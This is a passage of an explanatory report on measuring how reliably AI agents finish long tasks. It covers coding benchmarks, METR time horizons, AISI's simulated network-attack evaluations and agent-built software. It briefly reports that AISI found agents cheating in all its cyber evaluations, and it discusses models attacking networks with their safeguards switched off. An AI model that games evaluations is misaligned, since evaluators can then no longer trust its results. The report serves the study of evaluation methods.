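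Estimates of the residual can be very uncertain. With 50 tests of each repair and 50 complete runs, five of them successful, the paper's approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3. The agent's true shortfall could then be anything from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 10. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the complete runs, so testing the separate repairs more often would hardly help. (If no complete run succeeds, the logarithm has no finite value, a difficulty that the network attack in the next section raises.)

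The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the task and prepares the starting states. If two reasonable choices gave residuals with opposite signs, Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion. Their paper only proposes the procedure. They found no earlier study that carried out all of it, but two software benchmarks compared clean starts with continuous work.

### SWE-Milestone: building on one's own code

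*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups past changes from seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a piece of work with one purpose, such as moving to a new version of a database library, and changes 27 files on average. Some milestones depend on others. In independent tests, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real history, with all earlier work done correctly. In continuous tests, it starts once from an old release and builds every milestone on its own code.

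The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall is the share of the new feature's tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is (*F* + 1)/(*F* + *B* + 1), where *F* is the number of tests the agent fixed and *B* is the number of existing tests it broke.

An average milestone has 17 tests for the new feature and 6,218 existing tests. If an agent passes 15 of the 17 and breaks five existing tests, its recall is 88%, its precision 76% and its score 82%. If it breaks 100 instead, which is only 1.6% of the existing tests, its precision falls to 14% and its score to 24%.

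From clean starts, frontier models scored over 80%. In continuous work the best score was 38.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop on a single project, from 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Both the 80% and the 38% are partial scores. Deng and colleagues also report how many milestones the agents completed in continuous work, with every required test passing:

| Model and harness | Score | Milestones completed |
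|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.03% | 8.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.29% | 11.57% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, OpenHands | 26.47% | 12.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.25% | 13.37% |

Ranking these four combinations by score gives the reverse of ranking them by completion. They were chosen from 15 because they had the two highest results on each measure, and they differ in completion by a few milestones.

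Predicting whether agents will complete a whole project would require the share of its milestones that they complete in full from clean starts. Neither 80% nor 38% is the chance of completing a whole project, so the product rule doesn't apply to them directly. Raising 80% to the 14th power, for a project with the average number of milestones, gives 4%, but a milestone that scores 80% is usually unfinished.

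The drop does show that the starting state matters. An average over milestones falls if earlier mistakes make later milestones harder or cause their tests to fail, not just because there are more milestones. Deng and colleagues found that agents added new features at a nearly steady rate while the damage to existing ones built up. In the later milestones of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, failures carried over from earlier work made up a growing share of all failures.

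The size of the drop is harder to interpret. One unrepaired bug can make the same tests fail at several later milestones, and the agent seems to lose marks each time. Scores from clean starts are high partly because of how the team prepared the tasks. Annotators had a strong agent try each milestone separately and added missing details to the instructions until such agents typically scored 80 to 90%. They also checked the instructions in continuous runs, but mainly for gaps and missing dependencies. In continuous runs, the agent also carries on from a long earlier conversation, so the code is not the only difference between the two kinds of test.

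### ChainSWE: three bugs in a row

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the code from that of the conversation. They collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains of bugs that involve overlapping code. Of these chains, 97 have three bugs. They tested seven models on the chains in the same basic harness, with three ways of handling long conversations.

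The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from code with all earlier bugs correctly fixed. They fixed 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes but began a new conversation, and 36.9% when they kept the conversation as well. On average, the inherited code accounted for the whole drop and keeping the conversation didn't help, although GPT-5.5 gained a few points from it.

An earlier fix can make a later one fail by changing too much or too little. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files that had nothing to do with the bug, and all eight tests for a later bug failed because that bug involved two of those files. In another, the proper fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. Its next fix was correct in itself but failed because the other three files lacked the changes it needed. Changing too little caused about nine in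 ten of the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file.

The success rate fell with each step along the chain. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the three-bug chains, averaged over the three ways of handling conversations, with a new conversation for each bug. The last column is the product of the model's success rates from clean starts.

| Position in chain | Clean start | Agent's own earlier changes | Product of clean-start rates |
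|---|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% | 32.7% |

Later bugs were no harder than earlier ones when the agent began from a clean start. When it worked with inherited code, its success rates fell almost as they would if it could fix a bug only after fixing all the earlier ones. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from earlier failures preventing later fixes, and only a small part could be explained by the agent getting worse as it goes along.

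The results for whole chains support this reading. Averaged over all models and settings, the agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains from clean starts. This clean-start rate is in effect the product rule's prediction, since it combines separate tests within each chain before averaging. With inherited code, the agents completed 17.0% of the chains, so the horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or only about 0.16. ChainSWE's clean-start rate comes close to being a prediction for the whole chain, although Peng and colleagues list ChainSWE among the studies that didn't combine separate results into one.

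The partial score therefore fell by 38%, and the completion rate by 15%. A likely explanation is that the inherited code mostly caused failures in chains that already contained one. Agents that had fixed the first two bugs usually left the program in good enough condition for the third, while agents that had failed to fix one bug were more likely to fail on the next. Each further failure lowered the partial score but not the completion rate, because the chain already counted as incomplete.

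Jin and colleagues measure the damage differently, by counting failures on bugs that the same model had fixed from a clean start. In their simplest setting, these made up 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs, or 48%. They attribute all 318 to the inherited code. The published figures are consistent with one run per bug in each mode, so some of these cases may be luck. An agent with a 60% chance of fixing a bug in either mode would sometimes fix it from a clean start and fail with inherited code. The table by position is better evidence, because luck would not consistently lower one column.

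The chains are also short, and the team kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs from clean starts. Predictions may not match results as closely for chains of twenty bugs, or for chains with one very hard bug.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Many tasks don't come with checkpoints, but people can estimate how long a task takes. The research organisation METR uses this to compare agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits one logistic curve per agent to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time, the curve is

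*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *S* is the chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls. When *t* = *h*, success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a five-hour horizon needn't work for five hours. It completes about half of the tasks that take a person that long, at least among tasks like METR's, which come mostly from software, cybersecurity and machine learning.

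Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate then halves with each additional half-life, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

*S*(*t*) = ½^(*t*/*h*).

This is the product rule with each minute as a stage. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The evaluator can count an hour's work as one stage or as six and get the same prediction.

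The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR reported 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noisy data. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many necessary steps and that agents recover poorly from mistakes, but said it might not carry over to other kinds of task.

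### Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. METR's statement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks, while Ord's model predicts 93 minutes (0.32 × 289 minutes). The model implies that the agent should complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%.

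The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β sets the curve's steepness. The reported horizons imply a β of about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 0.58 for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5's curve is much flatter. A few more successes on very long tasks would flatten the curve and could lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent did as well as before on half-hour tasks.

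METR also had too few long tasks to estimate the upper part of the curve precisely. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* cites a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. At the lower end, Ord's rule would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27 minutes. Some of the mismatch may be noise, although if the 50% horizon were different, the 80% horizon probably would be too.

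By then, others had tried the Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = ½^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), which allows the failure rate to change. The rate is constant when *k* = 1 and falls over time when *k* is below 1. Gus Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's data and found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. A lower *k* would have explained its two horizons, but its *k* was similar to that of other agents.

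The next table applies the three curves to an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The middle column uses *k* = 0.6 and the last uses METR's two reported horizons.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 35% | 40% |
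| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A constant failure rate predicts too much success on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and too little on longer ones, compared with the other two curves. The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two differ most at very high and very low success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve, and that the data don't show which curve is right. An evaluator who needs 99% reliability would have to test the agent on many short tasks instead of relying on either curve.

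### Falling failure rates, or easier tasks?

A flat curve doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task. Yet across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give. At 16 hours the agent still succeeds 25% of the time, whereas a single three-hour half-life would predict 2.5%. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

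In the single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the problem is general. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a constant failure rate within every task, as long as the rate differs between tasks. It is equally compatible with a rate that rises as the agent works. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so METR can't use the model's curve to distinguish between these explanations, however precisely it measures the curve.

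Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour of the long task is less likely to fail than the first, so the two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed. If the rate rises, they are more likely to. Zhao made this comparison using METR's published data. For the typical frontier model, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a task of 1.3 to 1.4 hours, which suggests a rising rate.

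The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In METR's original data, the estimates for all five frontier models pointed that way even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the later data, the result depended on the source of the human times. It was clear for nine of ten frontier models when Zhao used all tasks, but for none when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The method also assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. The data can't confirm any of these assumptions. The same result could also occur if the difficulty of tasks for agents increases faster than the time people need to complete them.

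Other analysts have also concluded that the time a task takes a person is only a loose measure of its difficulty. Zhao cites a study by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded in every run of a METR task or failed in every run, compared with the 60% expected if the runs differed only by chance. Zhao also summarises a reply by Jonas Moss, whose model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. This changed the estimated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Running an agent several times on a very similar job may therefore be a better way to predict whether it will finish a particular job than knowing how long the job would take a person.

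### When part of a task is evidence about the whole

An agent that has done half of a task correctly is more likely to finish it than one that has just started, by an amount that depends on the curve. For a task at the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of finishing from the halfway point is √0.5, or 71%, if the failure rate is constant, and 83% on the flatter logistic curve fitted to Opus 4.5. The 83% applies whether the failure rate falls during each task or tasks differ in difficulty, because in the second case reaching halfway is a sign that the task is one of the easier ones. If all tasks were alike and the failure rate grew in proportion to the work done, the chance would be 59%.

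All these figures assume that the second half of the task is the same kind of work as the first, and that the first half is correct. Passing a checkpoint doesn't guarantee that, as the narrow fixes in ChainSWE showed. The estimate is most reliable for repetitive work with thorough checks, such as entering forty receipts. It is poor when one unfamiliar obstacle can take up most of the effort, as happened in Opus 4.5's game of Pokémon.

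People usually overestimate an agent's chance of finishing a task when they treat its partial score as that chance, or when they test stages only from clean starts. Early stages are often easier, or at least the ones developers have practised on most. An agent stuck at a late stage may have a high partial score but no chance of completing the task within any realistic budget.

Multiplying stage rates can also underestimate how often an agent completes whole tasks. This can happen when the rates are averaged over tasks the agent does reliably and tasks it does poorly, or when they come from single attempts and so leave out its ability to notice and repair mistakes. The error can be very large when tasks have many stages. For example, if an agent passes every stage on half of its tasks and passes each stage 60% of the time on the rest, its average stage rate is 80%. Multiplying that rate over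 30 stages gives a completion rate of about one in a thousand, but the agent actually completes about half of the tasks.

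## A 32-step simulated network attack: average progress and complete runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built a simulated company network for agents to attack. The test, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines, and the agent starts without login details.

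AISI also gives agents shorter hacking exercises that test one skill at a time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. Real attacks require dozens of steps in a row, and The Last Ones tests whether an agent can connect them.

### Why a risk assessor wants both numbers

The number of complete runs shows whether an agent can carry out the whole attack without human help. This matters when deciding whether to release a model, because such an agent could let someone with no hacking skills carry out an attack.

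The mean number of steps completed gives earlier warning because it can rank models that never finish. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. The mean is also relevant to attacks in which a person and an agent share the work, because an agent that reliably does half the steps could save a skilled attacker many hours even if it never completes the attack alone.

An agent that averages 16 of 32 steps per run could finish anywhere from none to half of its runs. If it had the same chance of failing at every step, it would finish about 22% of them.

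### Results in April and May 2026

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two results in May, one for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Agent | Reported | Complete runs | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart |

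The newer checkpoint's mean must be at least 19.2 steps, because its six complete runs alone contribute 192 steps. The Decoder, citing AISI's first results, reported two complete runs out of ten for GPT-5.5. The May post gives three and doesn't explain the change.

In the April figures, Mythos Preview's ten runs add up to about 220 steps, of which the three complete runs account for 96. The seven incomplete runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. This means most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from the runs it finished.

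Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more complete runs. AISI gave some older models fewer runs at that budget. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none above 10 million. Their lack of complete runs is therefore weaker evidence of inability than Opus 4.6's.

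AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint couldn't finish it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs.

All these results come from small networks without active defenders or defensive software, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulations also give the attacker access to the network from the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A complete run can overstate an agent's ability if the agent cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

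### What ten runs can show

Even if every run is valid, ten runs are compatible with a wide range of success rates. A 95% exact interval excludes a success rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For zero successes in ten runs, the upper limit is about 31%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025.

| Complete runs | 95% exact interval for the success rate |
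|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

When comparing two agents, it helps to ask how often equally good agents would differ this much by luck. If two equally good agents completed six of their combined 20 runs, one agent would have completed all six only about 1% of the time.

| Comparison | Complete runs out of 10 | Chance of a gap at least this large between equal agents |
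|---|---|---|
| Newer Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 6 and 0 | 1% |
| First Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 3 and 0 | 21% |
| Newer and first Mythos Preview | 6 and 3 | 37% |

The counts support the claim that the newer checkpoint completes The Last Ones more often than Opus 4.6. They don't establish that it beats the first checkpoint, though the Cooling Tower results also favor the newer one. GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint each had three complete runs, but they may not be equally good, since their true success rates could be 10% and 60%. Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each agent to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

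The means are uncertain too. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three runs and averaged 18 in the other seven. The standard error of its mean would be 2.2 steps if all seven failed runs ended at the same step, and larger otherwise. Opus 4.6's mean also has sampling error, so the six-step gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

### When no run is complete

An agent with a 5% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. It would look harmless in AISI's test, but an attacker who could afford 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends looking at the expected cost of a success. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, an attacker will spend $100 on average, which is much more worrying than "1%" sounds. (On a defended network, failed attempts could also cost the attacker by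 alerting somebody.)

The upper limit of the interval falls below 1% only after 368 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per run, that many runs would use about 37 billion tokens for one model on one task. In 2024, when complete successes on hard tasks were rarer than they are now, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate small probabilities with less compute.

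### The milestone method

The method applies the product rule to milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluator tests each milestone several times from a prepared start, so they can measure how the agent does on the third milestone even if it always fails the second.

A forum post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* (2024), gives an example with two milestones, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success. The chance of passing both is 1 in 400, so 100 complete runs would most likely produce no successes. About 95 of them would end at the first milestone, leaving little information about the second. If the evaluator instead tests each milestone 100 times, for about the same total cost, each should produce about five successes, and the variance of the estimate is about 9.5 times lower.

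If the agent never passes a milestone, a human expert helps it through. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked by how likely it was to choose them, and the expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the action in position *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The estimate therefore halves at each step even if the model's first choice is always right.

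Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both techniques on ten short tasks in programming, logic and mathematics, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each task in full 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. They graded the complete runs both by requiring a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and by looking only at the final answer. The table shows five of the tasks and the average over all ten.

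| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

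The milestone estimates were close to the observed rates when the agent had to pass every milestone. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and in seven cases the observed rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Agents often reached the right answer by a route the milestones didn't allow for. They skipped a step, guessed an intermediate result, or used units the evaluators didn't expect. The team had chosen tasks with a natural order, so the bias could be larger on tasks with more possible routes.

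For a risk assessor, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The expert technique did much worse than the milestones. On the doubling task, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert technique gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is what eight halvings would produce.

The starting state can bias the estimate in either direction. For the program-modification task, Højmark and colleagues got the 0.1% in the table by starting the second milestone from the agent's own solutions to the first. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. They compared both estimates with an observed rate of 1%, but that rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, and both estimates fall within its exact confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%.

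This was also the only task that agents solved less than 20% of the time. The study is good evidence that fixed milestones miss valid solutions, but it barely tests the method on the rare successes that method was meant for.

### From one attempt to many

Later work has considered attackers who make repeated attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) addresses how to forecast rare model behaviour over many attempts from a smaller sample. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what can be inferred about a long series of attempts when every recorded attempt has failed. They used a result from Phuong's team, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones.

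If the chance of success at each milestone were 8.8%, forty attempts would all fail only 2.5% of the time. At 8.8% per milestone, the chance of completing all four in one run is about 1 in 16,600. Ten failed complete runs, which take about as much work as forty milestone tests, would only put an upper bound of 31% on that chance. The milestone tests therefore give a much tighter bound, provided the method's assumptions hold.

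The risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose it must pass four milestones and gets 100 attempts, where each attempt is at a single milestone and has an 8.8% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is at most 0.6%. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, its chance is 98%, because it needs only four successes in 100 attempts. To keep the risk below 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could allow up to 185 attempts in the first case but only ten in the second.

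These limits assume that the agent does no better from the states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones, that it can't bypass a milestone, and that it doesn't improve as it works. The milestone tests don't check these assumptions, and Højmark and colleagues had already found agents taking other routes.

### A network with no planned route

AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has no planned route. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that simulation, no deliberately planted way in. This makes it hard to list the steps in advance, and AISI's headline results, from December 2026, are counts of complete runs.

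Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of its runs. The lower limit of the exact confidence interval for the success rate is 74% for GPT-6.2. For GPT-6, it is 72% if the interrupted run is left out and 62% if it counts as a failure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

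The five-hour figure in that headline is from GPT-6.2's fastest run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* also reported a time of just over five hours, without mentioning that other runs took longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2's median as 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429.

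A setup error also made the task shorter than AISI intended by letting the agents reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody to respond to an attack. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a better harness could improve them. But the setup error made the task easier, and the published results don't show how many runs would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

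## Software that agents are said to have finished

A large software project has no clear end point, unlike a simulated attack, which ends when the agent has taken over the network. An announcement that agents "built" a program can therefore mean four things: that they wrote the code, that the code compiles (a compiler can turn it into a program the computer can run), that the program passes a test suite, or that people can use it in place of the original. Each is usually harder than the one before. Code can compile even if half its functions do nothing, and a program can pass every test but be too slow to use.

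Three projects from 2026 reached different points on this scale. In January, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described a web browser that its agents had written (quoted in Willison 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a compiler for the programming language C. In July, Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described how agents had translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust. Carlini and Sumner both work at Anthropic. Sumner created Bun and joined when Anthropic bought it in December 2025.

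| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Agents at once | Hundreds, or about 2,000 | 16 | About 64 |
| Time | A week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost or usage | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Code | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines |

The dollar figures cover only the model, not the engineers' time. Bun's figure also leaves out the work done after the agents' code became part of the project.

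### The browser

Cursor set out to build a browser from scratch using AI agents. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. The figures of 2,000 agents and a week without human intervention come from *FastRender*, a reader's notes on an interview with Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project. Cursor's post mentions only hundreds of agents.

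The agents didn't write every part of the browser. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, listed existing libraries that the browser uses. He considered most of them reasonable, such as Skia for drawing graphics and HarfBuzz for arranging text. But two others do work closer to a browser's main job. The html5ever library reads web pages' HTML, and Taffy works out where to place things on the page in two common kinds of layout.

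Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, tried the browser a few days after the announcement, and Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reprints his notes. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon appeared near one of them, and the tab's title was garbled. So by then the code compiled and could display a page, which is a much weaker result than passing a test suite.

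Willison's forecasts show how much depends on the word "built". Earlier in January he had predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance. After seeing Cursor's, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. On 27 January Willison (2026) made a new prediction for 2029, that a small team would build a "production-grade" browser with AI assistance. Cursor's browser might satisfy the first prediction on a loose reading, but not the second.

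### The C compiler

Carlini wanted a compiler that was compatible with GCC, an established C compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access and chose their own tasks. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and tools around the agents. He collected existing compiler test suites and added new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes.

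Carlini also had to step in when the project stalled on the kernel. All 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. He then wrote a test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug was probably in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no finished compiler to use in this way.

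When it was announced, the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build a working Linux kernel, but it still needed GCC for some of the work. On ordinary PCs, Linux's startup code can be at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that code. Its assembler and linker, which produce machine code and join the pieces into one program, were buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video. The compiled programs also ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Carlini wrote that the compiler was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler".

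Tests by outsiders support him. *CCC vs GCC*, a post on the blog harshanu.space, describes a trial of the compiler on the kernel and on SQLite, a widely used database program. According to the summary in mindaslab's *Source* (2026), the compiler compiled every C file in the kernel, but linking failed because some of the information about how to join the files was wrong. SQLite gave correct results, so it would pass a test suite that checks only those, but it ran 737 to 158,000 times slower than the version compiled with GCC.

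The 99% is also high partly because the agents could see which tests failed and keep working on them. Randomly generated programs are a better check of how the compiler handles unfamiliar code. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, discusses a trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. He considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student's course project but not remotely comparable to production compilers. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, was generally impressed by the code. The two opinions are compatible, since a compiler can be well organised and still make too many mistakes for everyday use.

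The project's undated README file, *Claude's C Compiler*, claims more than Carlini's account does. It lists the database PostgreSQL as passing all 237 of its regression tests with the compiler's own assembler and linker. The README probably describes a later version of the compiler, in which GCC is optional.

### The Bun port

Sumner wanted the same program in a language that prevents some common memory errors. He asked for a close translation of the existing 535,496 lines, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The agents had a working original to copy and a large test suite that people had built up over years. The test suite is written in TypeScript, so it works on either version.

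Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust. Then he monitored the agents for 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. One agent translated each piece of code, and two others looked for bugs in it.

Sumner reported in *Bun Runtime Rewritten in Rust* that on 9 May the port passed 99.8% of the tests on one version of Linux. He also said there was a "very high" chance that he would throw all the code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Five days later, the port passed every test on all six platforms, including 60,624 on Debian Linux alone, with no tests skipped or deleted. Sumner then merged the port into the project's main code, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it.

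His caution was justified, as the port had at least 19 new bugs that the tests had missed. In one case, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real number. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The team has fixed all 19 bugs, and Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes.

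The port has been running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the latest public release was 1.3.14. This confirms that Anthropic was shipping an unreleased version, but not how well that version works. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from Sumner, whose employer sells both the model and Claude Code. Prisma, an outside company, launched its own public beta on the port and reported that the port handled the failures it had seen with the old version. In July, other users could get the port only as a preview.

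The next table places the three projects on the scale.

| Project | When first announced | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | January: code written | Within days: compiled and displayed pages |
| C compiler | February: passed 99% of tests in most suites, with some help from GCC | March: still mistranslated many random programs, so not a replacement |
| Bun port | 9 May: passed 99.8% of tests on one platform | June: replaced the original inside Claude Code |

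Bun got furthest, but that doesn't show its agents were the most capable. They had the newest model and the larger budget of the two projects with a known cost, and copying a working program is easier than designing one. Speed may have helped too, because the original could hardly change in the 11 days the rewrite took. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because developers keep adding features to the original, which then have to be added to the new version.

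### Would a maintainer accept the code?

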